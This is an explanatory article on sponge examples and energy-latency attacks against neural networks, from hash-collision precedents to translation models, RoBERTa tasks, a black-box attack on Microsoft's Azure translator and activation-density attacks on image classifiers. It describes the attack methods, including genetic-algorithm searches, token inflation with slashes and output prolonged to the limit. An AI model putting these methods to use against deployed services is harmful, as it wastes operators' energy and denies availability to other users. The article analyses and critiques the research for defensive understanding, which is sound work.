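# Sponge examples and energy-latency attacks on machine-learning systems: from image classifiers to language models

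## What inference costs and why the worst case matters

Sponge examples are inputs crafted to maximize the energy or time a machine-learning model uses, relative to ordinary inputs of the same size. They are one kind of energy-latency attack, which is any attack that aims to raise the computation, energy or delay of inference. Inference means running a trained model, as when a phone labels a photograph or a chatbot writes a reply. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues named the attack in *Sponge Examples* (2020), and later researchers extended it from image classifiers and translation systems to the large language models behind chatbots. The victim model may still return the right answer, but it takes longer or uses more electricity to do so.

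### The cost of a forward pass

A neural network is a series of layers, each with a large table of numbers called weights. To process an input, the computer turns it into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by the first layer's weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the result to the next layer. Running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, and the chip has to fetch a million weights from memory. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the energy a pass uses depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses.

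In the simplest case, both counts depend only on the network's design and the size of the input. Every photograph of a given size goes through the same multiplications, so none takes noticeably more work than another. A sponge example can work only if some part of the system does more or less work depending on what the input contains.

Energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 300 watts for 2 seconds uses 600 joules; one that draws 200 watts for 10 seconds uses 2,000. Power itself has a static part, which the chip draws merely by being switched on, and a dynamic part, which rises with activity:

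E = (P_static + P_dynamic) × t

An attacker can therefore try to make the chip busier or keep it running longer, and a longer run also adds static energy. Power readings alone can mislead because, as Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, a job with lower average power can use more total energy if it takes longer. They also insist on naming the boundary of the measurement, since the energy used by a graphics processor (GPU), by the server around it and by the whole data centre are different quantities. Latency, the delay between request and response, also differs from energy use, since a request waiting in a queue can have high latency while using almost no energy of its own.

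### Availability as a security property

Computer security has three classic aims, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines for federal agencies in *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004). Confidentiality means restricting who may see information. Integrity means protecting information against improper change or destruction. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

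For years, research on attacking neural networks concentrated on integrity and confidentiality. The best-known attack, the adversarial example, violates integrity by making small changes to an input that lead the model to the wrong answer. Other attacks breach confidentiality by extracting facts about the training data. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) dates serious attention to availability from the 2020 sponge paper. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning now lists energy-latency attacks under "availability breakdown".

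Most older attacks on availability overwhelm a network connection or server with too many requests, or with requests that are too large. Operators respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that those limits often fail against an energy-latency attack because a single well-formed request of ordinary size can trigger a disproportionate amount of computation inside the model. A monitor that checks only whether answers are correct may also miss the attack, because many of these attacks don't change the answer.

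### Average case and worst case

Ordinary software had this problem first. A hash table, one of the most common ways for a program to store data, keeps items in numbered buckets. A short calculation called the hash function gives each item's bucket number, so the program searches only one bucket to find it. With ordinary data the items spread out, and inserting n of them takes time proportional to n. If all n items land in one bucket, the program must compare each new item with every item already there, which takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons, or about four billion for 90,000 items.

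The worst case practically never happens by chance, so programmers were content with good average performance. But an attacker can cause it on purpose. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) calculated strings that collide in the hash tables of the programming language Perl. They targeted two versions of Perl with different hash functions. Strings that collided in one version spread out normally in the other, so each set served as a control. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to insert about 90,000 short strings designed to collide in that version, and less than 2 seconds to insert about the same number designed for the other. Finding the strings took about an hour of computing, and an attacker could reuse them.

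Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts, so that an outsider cannot predict which items will collide. They also found that simple limits already protected some programs. The Apache web server, for instance, combined header fields with a routine whose running time also grew quadratically, but it accepted at most 100 fields per request, too few to make the routine slow. Gu and colleagues propose similar limits, which they call work budgets, for neural networks.

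Efforts to make neural networks efficient gave them a comparable gap. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, and some networks stop at an early layer when an input looks easy. Both measures save energy on typical inputs but guarantee no savings on unusual ones. Shumailov and colleagues call the difference between average-case and worst-case energy use, for inputs of the same size, the energy gap. They also note that providers who know the average efficiency of their hardware can charge per query instead of per unit of energy. A query that uses an unusual amount of energy then earns the provider no more than one that uses little.

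Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively established. Most studies of these attacks instead search for inputs that use a lot of energy and report the most energy-intensive ones they find, so their results give only a lower bound on the energy gap.

Sponge examples also have a precedent in attacks on batteries. Frank Stajano and Ross Anderson, who later co-wrote the sponge paper, described "sleep deprivation torture" of battery-powered devices in 1999, according to *Wireless sensor network denial of sleep attack*. In 2004 Martin, Hsiao and colleagues measured such attacks on a laptop and two handheld computers in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers*. One of their attacks closely resembles a sponge example because it uses input data to make a sound program draw more power. They made an animated image with identical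 frames, which looked like a still to the user. The laptop drew 18.4 watts while displaying it, compared with 10.2 watts for a real still.

Martin and colleagues estimated that an attacker could shorten the battery life of handheld computers by a factor of 30 to 280. They calculated battery life, relative to a device that sleeps all the time, as 1/(1 − D + rD), where D is the fraction of time the device is active and r is its active power draw divided by its sleeping power draw. An attack that keeps the device awake sets D to 1, which reduces relative battery life to 1/r. For the devices they considered, r ranged from 30 to 280.

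The comparison, however, is with a device that nobody ever uses. The same paper gives 0.0035 as a typical value of D, which is about ten 30-second uses a day. At that value, the formula shows that a device with r = 280 ordinarily lasts only about half as long as a sleeping one, so the attack shortens its ordinary life by a factor of about 142, roughly half the headline figure.

### How a language model generates text

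Most of the large effects in later research come from language models and depend on how these models produce text. Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Software called a tokeniser splits the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and common words usually need fewer tokens than rare or misspelt ones. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which one common vocabulary splits into four tokens. Mistyping one letter leaves the word at 16 characters but increases the count to seven tokens. Two inputs with the same number of characters can therefore have different numbers of tokens.

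A tokeniser might split the prompt "Name the capital of France." into six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes all six in a single forward pass. For each token it computes, among other things, three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the strength of each match determines how much the corresponding value contributes to the result. This step, called attention, lets "Name" and "capital" influence how the model processes "France". At the end of the pass, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the system selects one, such as "Paris".

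In the second phase, decode, the model takes "Paris" as the newest token, and another forward pass produces a full stop. The model then takes the full stop as input, and the next pass produces the end-of-sequence token, a special token that ends generation when selected. The answer has taken three forward passes, one for prefill and two for decode. Producing text one token at a time, with each step depending on all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive generation.

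The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change from step to step, so the system stores them in the KV cache instead of computing them again. In the example, the cache holds six entries after prefill, seven once the model has processed "Paris" and eight after the full stop. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives a size of about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. At that size, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 50 gigabytes.

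The length of a prompt does not determine the number of decode passes. A six-token prompt that asks for a history of France might require several thousand. Generation stops when the model selects the end-of-sequence token or reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the operator allows for one request.

In prefill, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token of the prompt, so arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decode, the chip loads the weights for a single token, uses them once and then waits for memory again, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. As a result, according to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill draws high power for a short time, while decode draws lower power over many steps. Because energy is power multiplied by time, decode can easily use more energy than prefill despite its lower power.

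*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that total energy rose linearly with output length. Long prompts also add delay. With the output fixed at 128 tokens, prefill accounted for more of the delay than decode once the prompt passed roughly 2,000 tokens. But an attacker has to send a long prompt in full, so a simple size limit can catch it, while a short prompt that leads to a long output would pass the same limit.

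Niu and colleagues give a formula for the data that the chip must read to produce one output token:

bytes per token = M/B + K × L

Here M is the size of the weights, B the number of requests handled in the same decode step, K the size of one token's cache entry and L the number of tokens in the history so far. In each step, the machine reads the weights once for all the requests but reads each request's history separately. With a hypothetical 16 gigabytes of weights and 16 requests in a step, each request's share of the weights is 1 gigabyte per token, however long its text, while its cache reading grows with every token it adds. Niu and colleagues combined these two quantities with the time per token, fitted the coefficients separately for each model and machine, and predicted the energy use of held-out workloads to within 3.73 percent.

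A longer output thus adds steps, and each later step reads a slightly longer history. For a prompt of p tokens and an output of n, the cache reads total roughly np + n²/2 entries. The squared term stays small compared with the work of using the weights until the text is long, which is probably why Wang and colleagues saw a linear relationship. An attacker who wants to greatly increase a language model's workload will therefore mostly try to increase the number of steps.

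### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters to calculate how small changes to an input would affect energy use or latency, and keeps changing the input to increase it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send an input, observe the response and try again. Gu and colleagues note that the response time can be enough to guide this search. In a transferred attack, the attacker develops the input on a different model, often one they can run privately, and then uses it on the target.

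Of the 21 inference-time entries in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, only three are black-box, and another six are white-box attacks that also transfer to other models. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access, which is true of some of them but makes the published record sound more practical than it is. White-box results are still useful for testing a system against the strongest attacker it could face, but they do not show that a stranger with an ordinary account could do the same.

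### The amplification factor

Researchers usually report the size of an effect as a ratio. The amplification factor is the cost of the attack input divided by the cost of comparable ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues write it as

AF = M(attack input) / median of M over the matched ordinary inputs

where M is whatever the study measures: tokens, operations, seconds or joules. "Matched" means that the ordinary inputs ran on the same model and hardware with the same settings, and that they belong to the same kind of task and have similar length. If the attacker started from a real input and modified it, the original takes the place of the median.

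A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an attack prompt makes a model generate 4,000 tokens, and the service takes 0.4 seconds to start and 0.01 seconds per token. One analyst compares the attack with short factual questions, which typically produce 20 tokens, and another with essay requests, which typically produce 1,000.

| Ordinary inputs | Ordinary cost | Attack cost | Factor in tokens | Factor in seconds |
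|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 20 tokens, 0.6 s | 4,000 tokens, 40.4 s | 200 | 67 |
| Requests for essays | 1,000 tokens, 10.4 s | 4,000 tokens, 40.4 s | 4 | 3.9 |

The attack is the same in every cell, but its factor ranges from 3.9 to 200. The relevant row depends on what the service is for. The first row is a concern for operators of a help desk that answers factual questions, while operators of a writing assistant already plan for 1,000-token outputs.

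The choice of measure matters as much in real data. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. Bro took 44.50 minutes of processor time to handle a batch of attack packets, against 0.86 minutes for the same number of random packets, a factor of about 52. The hash-table code alone took 43.78 minutes for the attack packets and 0.02 minutes for the random ones, a factor of about 2,200. An operator would care about the factor of 52, since the whole program has to keep up with the traffic.

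Gu and colleagues add some rules that many published studies break. Researchers must not choose the ordinary inputs by the quantity under attack. If the analyst in the invented case had compared the attack only with other requests that ran to 4,000 tokens, the factor would have been 1. A given factor in tokens or operations does not imply the same factor in seconds, because memory traffic and fixed overheads also take time. A very small baseline inflates the ratio and a baseline of zero leaves it undefined, so in these cases they ask for the absolute figures, which a reader can judge without knowing how the researchers chose the baseline.

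## The first sponge examples: definition, search methods and results

Shumailov and colleagues put two restrictions on the inputs they design to maximise energy use and latency. The attacker may not enlarge the input, so a text keeps its number of characters and an image its number of pixels. The attacker also may not use values outside the range the model accepts. They posted a first version of the paper in June 2020 and a revision in May 2021, with new measurements and a test on a commercial service. The figures below come from the revision unless attributed to the first version.

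### Where the definition draws the line

A sponge example succeeds if it takes a lot of energy or time to process, even if the model's answer is correct. An adversarial example has to cause a wrong answer, and it usually takes no more energy or time to process than the original input. One input could have both effects, but neither implies the other.

The definition also excludes request flooding and very long documents, which rate and size limits can catch. A sponge example stays within those limits and increases the energy or time needed to process a single request.

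Naturally hard inputs are more difficult to separate from sponge examples, because the two differ only in how they came about. Someone who pastes a list of chemical names into a translator may cause a lot of extra work without meaning to, and the input uses as much energy as it would in a deliberate attack. Shumailov and colleagues accept that worst-case inputs may turn up by chance, and recommend that developers use sponge searches in routine safety testing to find them first.

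### More steps or fewer zeros

Shumailov and colleagues start from two hypotheses about why inputs of equal size could take different amounts of energy or time to process. The first concerns the number of steps. In their pseudocode for a translation model, the loop that generates the text ends only when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. They call it an "unbounded loop" in the slides for a conference talk.

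They give the cost of that loop as proportional to

input tokens × output tokens × input embedding size × output embedding size

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Shumailov and colleagues say an attacker could manipulate all four quantities, but in an ordinary translation model the designer fixes the embedding sizes, which leaves only the two token counts. An attack that turned 4 input tokens into 16 and 10 output tokens into 200 would multiply the product of the four quantities by 80. Measured energy would probably rise less, because the chip also uses energy to fetch the weights at every step, and that amount per step does not depend on the length of the text.

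The attacker can control the first count through the tokeniser. The typing error in the 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" raised its count from four tokens to seven because it broke the last piece, "aphobia", into four. Shumailov and colleagues then take eight letters and put a slash after each one, which also makes 16 characters. No two neighbouring characters in this string form a piece in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser produces 16 tokens. This is the maximum for 16 ordinary letters and punctuation marks, because every token covers at least one character. Unusual spelling can therefore at most quadruple the token count for a word like this one.

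The length of the output has no such natural limit. Strange input tokens can lead the model to produce a long, strange translation, and each extra output token requires another run through the loop.

The second hypothesis is that an input takes more energy to process when it produces fewer zeros inside the network, because some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero or compressing zeros in memory. Many networks produce these zeros by passing each intermediate sum through the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Image classifiers normally do the same number of steps for every picture, so reducing the number of zeros was the only available way to raise their energy use, and the increase was just 1 to 3 percent in simulation.

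The two hypotheses correspond to two terms in the formula for energy. Shumailov and colleagues write dynamic power as

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Fewer zeros raise α, while more steps raise the running time t by which total power is multiplied. An attacker can also affect frequency and temperature indirectly, since a hot chip slows itself down. The searches did not aim for this, but on some occasions they heated the GPU past the point where it slows down, and sometimes they crashed its driver software.

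Some early readers missed the difference between the two routes. When Schneier on Security's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* (2020) reposted the announcement of the attack, David Leppik commented that a feed-forward network has no loops and so can do only a fixed amount of processing. This is true of an image classifier, but a translation system runs such a network inside a loop, and the largest effects in the paper come from that loop.

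### Three attackers and one search method

Shumailov and colleagues consider three attackers: a white-box attacker; an interactive black-box attacker, who can query the target without limit and measure time or energy; and a blind attacker, who can't measure anything and has to rely on transferred inputs.

All three assume that the target processes one input at a time on a single chip and has no rate limit apart from the chip's own protection against overheating. Commercial language models now usually process many requests together, so the results below describe the energy and time used by one request, not the delay it would cause for other users.

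To find sponge examples in text, Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on breeding. It works as follows:

1. The program fills a pool with random strings of the chosen length.
2. It runs each string through the model and gives it a fitness score, which is its cost.
3. It keeps the costliest tenth of the pool as parents.
4. It makes new strings by crossover, joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another and sometimes swapping the two parts.
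5. It mutates the new strings by changing some of their contents at random, and returns to step 2.

For example, joining the front of "availability" to the end of "exploitation" gives "availtation", which a random change turns into "availnation". The procedure requires no understanding of language because it selects strings by how much energy or time the model takes to process them.

The search by trial and selection differs between attackers only in its fitness score. Black-box attackers use the measured time or energy, while white-box attackers use an estimate of the number of operations, calculated from the network's structure and parameters. For images, white-box attackers can also use calculus to find which small change to each pixel would help. Text tokens cannot be changed by small amounts, so for text even white-box attackers have to search by trial and selection.

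The main language experiments used a pool of 1,000 strings and 1,000 rounds, or about a million evaluations per search. Nearly all the searches levelled off within 100 rounds, so this was more than they needed. The program soon found the tokeniser's weakness without help and began to insert backslashes between characters. Joining two such strings sometimes put two ordinary characters side by side, which wasted part of the effect, so Shumailov and colleagues added the occasional swap of the two parts in step 4.

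*Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks* measured energy use on an Intel Xeon processor, on a GeForce 1080 Ti GPU and in a simulator of an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip built for one kind of task. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses, and assigns 1,950 picojoules to fetching a 32-bit number from main memory and 3.7 to a multiplication. Because one fetch uses as much energy as 527 multiplications, the simulated result depends heavily on memory traffic.

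In a test on an English-French translator, black-box searches guided by GPU time and by GPU energy both succeeded, and the strings the search selected for time also used more energy in the simulator. Energy was the more stable measure because time varied with the state of the hardware. But hardware added serious noise to both measures, and in some black-box runs on two servers with similar configurations, energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10.

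### Results on language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested several translation models, which generate text one token at a time, and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that reads a text and returns scores. They used RoBERTa for tests of language understanding, including CoLA, in which the model judges whether a sentence is acceptable English. The table gives average GPU energy for the white-box search. "Ordinary" texts come from each task's evaluation data, and "random" texts are unoptimised random strings. The last column is calculated from the others.

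| Task and input size in characters | Ordinary (J) | Random (J) | Sponge (J) | Sponge ÷ ordinary | Sponge ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 15 | 2.87 | 3.02 | 3.17 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| CoLA, 50 | 3.38 | 6.31 | 6.99 | 2.06 | 1.11 |
| WSC (pronouns), 15 | 4.29 | 13.49 | 38.11 | 8.89 | 2.83 |
| WSC (pronouns), 50 | 6.00 | 81.02 | 159.93 | 26.64 | 1.97 |
| English-French, 15 | 9.49 | 25.77 | 40.98 | 4.32 | 1.59 |
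| English-German (2016 task), 15 | 8.57 | 13.29 | 238.68 | 27.84 | 17.95 |
| English-German (2018 task), 15 | 28.39 | 38.49 | 874.86 | 30.81 | 22.73 |
| English-Russian, 15 | 33.18 | 91.51 | 876.94 | 26.43 | 9.58 |

A 15-character sponge example raised the energy of an English-German translation from about 8.6 to 239 joules, while one of the same length raised the energy of a CoLA judgement by only 11 percent. The translation time rose from 0.09 to 2.09 seconds. The paper's column heading gives these times in milliseconds, but that must be an error, because using 239 joules in 2.09 milliseconds would require 114 kilowatts and the graphics card has a limit of 250 watts.

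An attacker can do little when the model processes the text once and stops, as it does on CoLA. In the simulator, the CoLA sponge examples used 584 millijoules at 15 characters, 669 at 30 and 781 at 50. This is an almost exactly linear increase, with a fixed amount of about 500 millijoules plus roughly 5.6 for each character. The attacker controls only the per-character part, which a limit on input length bounds.

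The translation results suggest a different limit. In the simulator, ordinary sentences used a mean of 1,571 millijoules on the 2016 English-German model, with a standard deviation of 302. The sponge examples used a mean of 48,446 millijoules, with a standard deviation of only 0.06. Energy use also barely varied among the sponge examples for the 2018 English-German model and the English-Russian model, and the means for all three models were within 4 percent of one another. Near-identical sponge examples could explain the lack of variation within one model, but probably not the similar means across three. Most likely, the translations all reached the same output limit. If so, the factor of about 28 depends on a software setting, and a higher limit would have produced a larger factor.

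The English-French sponge examples used only 8,494 millijoules in the simulator and varied more, so the search probably never found a string that kept this model generating up to the limit. That would explain why the factors for two translation models tested in the same way are as far apart as 4 and 28.

### Random strings as a test of the definition

On every language task in the paper, random strings used more energy than ordinary text of the same size. Random strings contain few of the common pieces in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits them into more tokens. Shumailov and colleagues compare the use of random strings to barrage jamming, which blocks a radio receiver by broadcasting noise on every frequency.

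Whether random strings count as sponge examples depends on the definition. They qualify if a sponge example is any input of normal size that takes an abnormally large amount of energy or time to process. If someone must have designed the input to maximise energy use or latency, they don't qualify, even when an attacker sends them on purpose. The narrower definition is more useful because it makes random strings a control. Researchers can then compare sponge examples with ordinary text to measure how much damage an attacker can do, and with random text to measure how much of that damage required the search.

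The tasks differ widely by the second measure, the comparison with random strings. For CoLA, the million evaluations produced strings 5 to 11 percent more demanding than random ones. The gain was 59 percent for English-French translation. For English-German translation, the search found strings about 18 to 23 times as demanding as random ones, so it exposed behavior that random input almost never triggers. Testing with random strings will therefore give an operator a fair idea of a classifier's worst case, but it could miss nearly all of the problem in a translation model.

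### The larger figures in the first version

According to the abstract of the first version, the attack increased energy consumption "by a factor of 10 to 200". The researchers reported slowdowns of "over 100 times" in their own announcement, *How to jam neural networks*, on Light Blue Touchpaper. The revised abstract gives a factor of 30 for language models.

Most of the difference between the two versions' results seems to come from a fixed amount of energy that the revised simulator includes and the first one left out, perhaps for fetching the model's weights from memory. For CoLA at 15 characters, Shumailov and colleagues originally reported a factor of 20.25 under a heading that referred to GPU energy, but the factor is the ratio of two simulated values, 87.11 millijoules for the sponge examples and 4.30 for ordinary text. In the revision, these values are 583.56 and 504.93, and the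 factor is 1.16. Both values are about 500 millijoules higher than before, as is the value for random strings.

The attack was the same, but the first calculation divided by a baseline that left out nearly all of the energy used. In the first version, measured GPU time for the same CoLA inputs had risen by a factor of only 1.23, which was a sign that something was wrong. The factor of nearly 200 in the original abstract came from the same error, in a ratio of simulated energy use for the pronoun task at an input size of 40.

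### Why a task that writes nothing reaches 26×

The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) asks a model which noun a pronoun refers to. In "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset", the model chooses between "Jim" and "Kevin". Sponge examples of 50 characters raised GPU energy on this task from 6.0 to 159.9 joules, almost as steep a rise as in translation. Longer output can't explain this rise, because the model generates no text.

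Token inflation cannot be the whole explanation, and something in the WSC procedure must also multiply the amount of computation. The CoLA and WSC tests both used RoBERTa, so the same tokeniser limits apply to a 50-character string in either. But the sponge examples for WSC used 13 times as much energy in the simulator as those for CoLA, while ordinary texts for the two tasks differed by a factor of only 1.4.

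The likely cause is a step that comes before the model. *RoBERTa* (2019) reports that, for this kind of data, its developers used spaCy, a program that analyses grammar, to extract candidate noun phrases from the sentence. The model then scored the candidates against one another. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, describe the method as a multiple-choice test whose options come from the sentence. The model calculates how well each candidate would replace the pronoun.

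An ordinary short sentence has two or three candidates. A string of disconnected fragments may have many more, if spaCy treats the fragments as nouns, and each extra candidate requires more scoring. Longer strings can contain more candidates, which fits the rise in the energy factor from 8.9 at 15 characters to 16.1 at 30 and 26.6 at 50. It would also explain why even random 50-character strings used 13.5 times as much energy as ordinary sentences. Documentation that Hugging Face hosts for fairseq, the software that Shumailov and colleagues used, mentions a separate, more efficient implementation for data that always has exactly two candidates.

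This explanation is an inference. Shumailov and colleagues do not report the number of candidates, and their first version offered only a general guess that the differences between tasks depend on the detail of the task and the richness of the dictionary. If the inference is right, the attacker exploited a loop outside the neural network, in the program that decides how often to run the network. An operator could then limit the computation with an admission cap, which restricts how many candidates reach the model.

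### Sponge examples on an unfamiliar model

The blind attacker did much worse. Shumailov and colleagues made sponge examples for the 2016 English-German model and sent them to three other translation models. These inputs raised GPU energy by a factor of 40.9 on the original model, but only by factors of 2.8 on the English-French model, 1.8 on the 2018 English-German model and 2.7 on the English-Russian model. Results were similar for processor time, processor energy and simulated energy, with increases by factors of 1.6 to 3.3 on the other three models.

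The factor of 40.9 is higher than the 27.8 in the earlier table, although the model is the same. Most of the difference comes from the ordinary sentences, which used 6.4 joules instead of 8.6. The sponge examples used 260 joules instead of 239.

The transferred factors look even weaker beside those for random strings. In the main experiment, random strings raised GPU energy by factors of 2.7 for English-French, 1.4 for the 2018 English-German model and 2.8 for English-Russian. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from separate runs with different baselines, but on these figures a blind attacker has little reason to prefer a transferred sponge example to a random string. The transferred effect probably comes from token inflation, which affects any model with a similar vocabulary. The ability to prolong a translation until it reaches the output limit seems specific to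 the particular model.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft Azure's translator, as interactive black-box attackers. They knew nothing about the model behind it and used only the response time as the fitness score. Each input had 50 characters, the pool held 500 strings, and they ran the search four times for 50 rounds each. An ordinary text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest sponge example took about 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. (One web conversion of the paper repeats digits, so that these times appear as 111 milliseconds and 666 seconds.)

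All four searches found very slow inputs. Network trouble cannot explain the delays, because they appeared both in Azure's reported processing times and in measurements on the requesting machine. The translations ran to thousands of characters, which indicates that the sponge examples had lengthened the output, as in the laboratory. Azure still reported confidence scores above 0.9, so an operator checking only for low confidence would have noticed nothing.

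The factor of 6,000 calls for more caution than the 6 seconds because it divides the slowest response time by the average ordinary one, which gives a larger number than comparing two averages would. The baseline of 1 millisecond is also surprisingly fast. On the researchers' own GPU, the translation models needed between 0.09 and 0.31 seconds for an ordinary text of 15 characters. Azure surely had better hardware, but 1 millisecond is so short that some of the ordinary answers may have come from a cache, a store of earlier results. If a fresh translation took 50 milliseconds, the factor would be 120.

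The output length also suggests a number of that order, since it grew from 50 characters to several thousand, perhaps a hundredfold. Shumailov and colleagues infer that energy use on Azure probably rose by a factor in the thousands as well, but they could not measure it. None of the GPU energy factors in the revised paper exceeds 41.

Caching also seems to have disturbed the search. Strings that were slow in one round were often fast in the next, which did not happen on the researchers' own machines. They suspect that Azure had stored the translations and returned them with almost no computation. If so, an attacker could not keep sending the same sponge example and would need a steady supply of different ones. The search found new ones each time, but it needed many queries.

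The four runs required about 100,000 queries, and the researchers made about 200,000 in all, including tests. A rate limit would have slowed them considerably, since a single run of 25,000 queries takes about seven hours at one query per second. But it would not stop an attacker who already had a collection of sponge examples from sending one with every permitted request.

As precautions during the test, the researchers paid for the service, sent one input at a time and worked at night in the data centre's time zone. They also kept inputs to 50 characters, although Azure accepted up to 10,000 per request and they expected longer inputs to have a greater effect. Before publication, they notified Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper with the Azure team. They later worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit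 research organisation.

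## Activation density: why image classifiers cost only slightly more

Because an image classifier does the same number of steps for every picture, an attacker can only change how many of the values inside the network are zero. On most hardware this makes little or no difference, and even on chips that skip zeros, the extra energy and time have a fixed upper limit.

### Where the zeros come from

Activation density is the share of a network's internal values that are not zero, and activation sparsity is the share that are zero. In a typical classifier, the zeros come from ReLU, a function that replaces the negative sums in each layer with 0. If four sums are 3, −2, 0.5 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3, 0, 0.5 and 0. Half of the results are non-zero, so the activation density is 0.5.

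Activation density varies with the picture because the sums do. In *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) ran 500 ordinary images through a small classifier and found that sparsity varied by nearly 6 percent, and execution time on a simulated chip that skips zeros by nearly 10 percent.

Each zero saves work in the next layer if the chip skips multiplications by zero or compresses zeros in memory. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) reports that some phones contain such chips and that some software exploits activation zeros on ordinary processors.

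GPU code usually multiplies whole blocks of numbers in a fixed pattern, and a zero in the block takes as long as any other number. The zeros fall in different places for every picture, and checking for them one by one would generally take longer than multiplying. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary dense GPU code does not skip arbitrary zeros. Nvidia's A100 can save time if two out of every four weights are zero, but the weights are the same for all inputs, so an attacker who controls only the picture cannot undo that saving.

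### Searching for dense images

Shumailov and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the following quantity to minimise:

−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

Here a_l is the list of activations in layer l, and ‖a_l‖₂ is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. Because of the minus sign, minimising the expression maximises the sum of the norms. The search uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels together.

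The norm is only a rough stand-in for density, since it also grows when an already positive value increases. A layer with the values 10, 0, 0 and 0 has a norm of 10 and a density of 0.25, while a layer with four values of 1 has a norm of 2 and a density of 1. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), which applies the idea to model training, reports that using the norm as the objective increased the size of the active values without changing their number.

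When the attacker changes the picture instead of the model, the objective raises density. On ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, the density after ReLU rose from 0.596 to 0.685. The gradient search doesn't always raise density as much as possible, however. On DenseNet-201, the genetic algorithm from the text experiments found denser images.

Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan used an objective closer to a count of non-zero activations. They pass each activation a through tanh(βa), which is 0 when a is 0 and quickly approaches 1 as a grows. With β set to 20, an activation of 0.1 scores 0.96 and an activation of 10 scores 1. The two example layers above would score 1 and 4, the number of non-zero values in each. A second term in the objective penalises any change in the predicted class.

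The resulting images shift many sums from just below zero to just above it. ReLU no longer sets these values to zero, but they are so small that they hardly affect the answer. Krithivasan and colleagues submitted their paper in April 2020, two months before the first version of the sponge paper appeared, so the two groups seem to have had the idea independently.

### The ceiling on simulated energy

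Shumailov and colleagues tested seven classifiers on their simulated chip, which uses zero-skipping and compression. The table gives the average energy for natural photographs and for the most demanding crafted images. The fourth column compares the energy for natural images with what the same chip would use without either technique. The increases and ceilings are calculated from the other columns.

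| Classifier | Natural (mJ) | Crafted (mJ) | Natural ÷ no savings | Increase | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 0.871 | 3.1% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 160.6 | 164.7 | 0.842 | 2.6% | 19% |
| ResNet-101 | 253.0 | 258.5 | 0.839 | 2.2% | 19% |
| DenseNet-121 | 147.2 | 152.6 | 0.755 | 3.6% | 32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 282.3 | 288.4 | 0.711 | 2.2% | 41% |
| DenseNet-201 | 234.9 | 239.8 | 0.747 | 2.1% | 34% |
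| MobileNetV2 | 85.1 | 87.5 | 0.821 | 2.9% | 22% |

Processing a natural image with ResNet-18 already takes 0.871 times the energy that the chip would use if it skipped no operations. An image that produced no zeros would therefore take 1/0.871, or 1.148, times as much energy as a natural one, so no input can increase energy use by more than about 15 percent.

The ceiling for DenseNet-161 is much higher, at 41 percent, but an attacker probably can't get near it. Shumailov and colleagues also calculated how dense each network could become. They used the whole range of permitted pixel values to work out a lower and an upper bound for every value inside the network. If both bounds are zero, that value stays zero for every image. The density of DenseNet-161, counted over all its internal values, cannot exceed 0.811, and natural images already reach 0.751. If energy kept rising with density at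 the rate seen in the experiment, reaching the maximum density would add about 10 percent to energy use. For DenseNet-121, the calculated limit is 0.829, and the crafted images had already reached 0.826.

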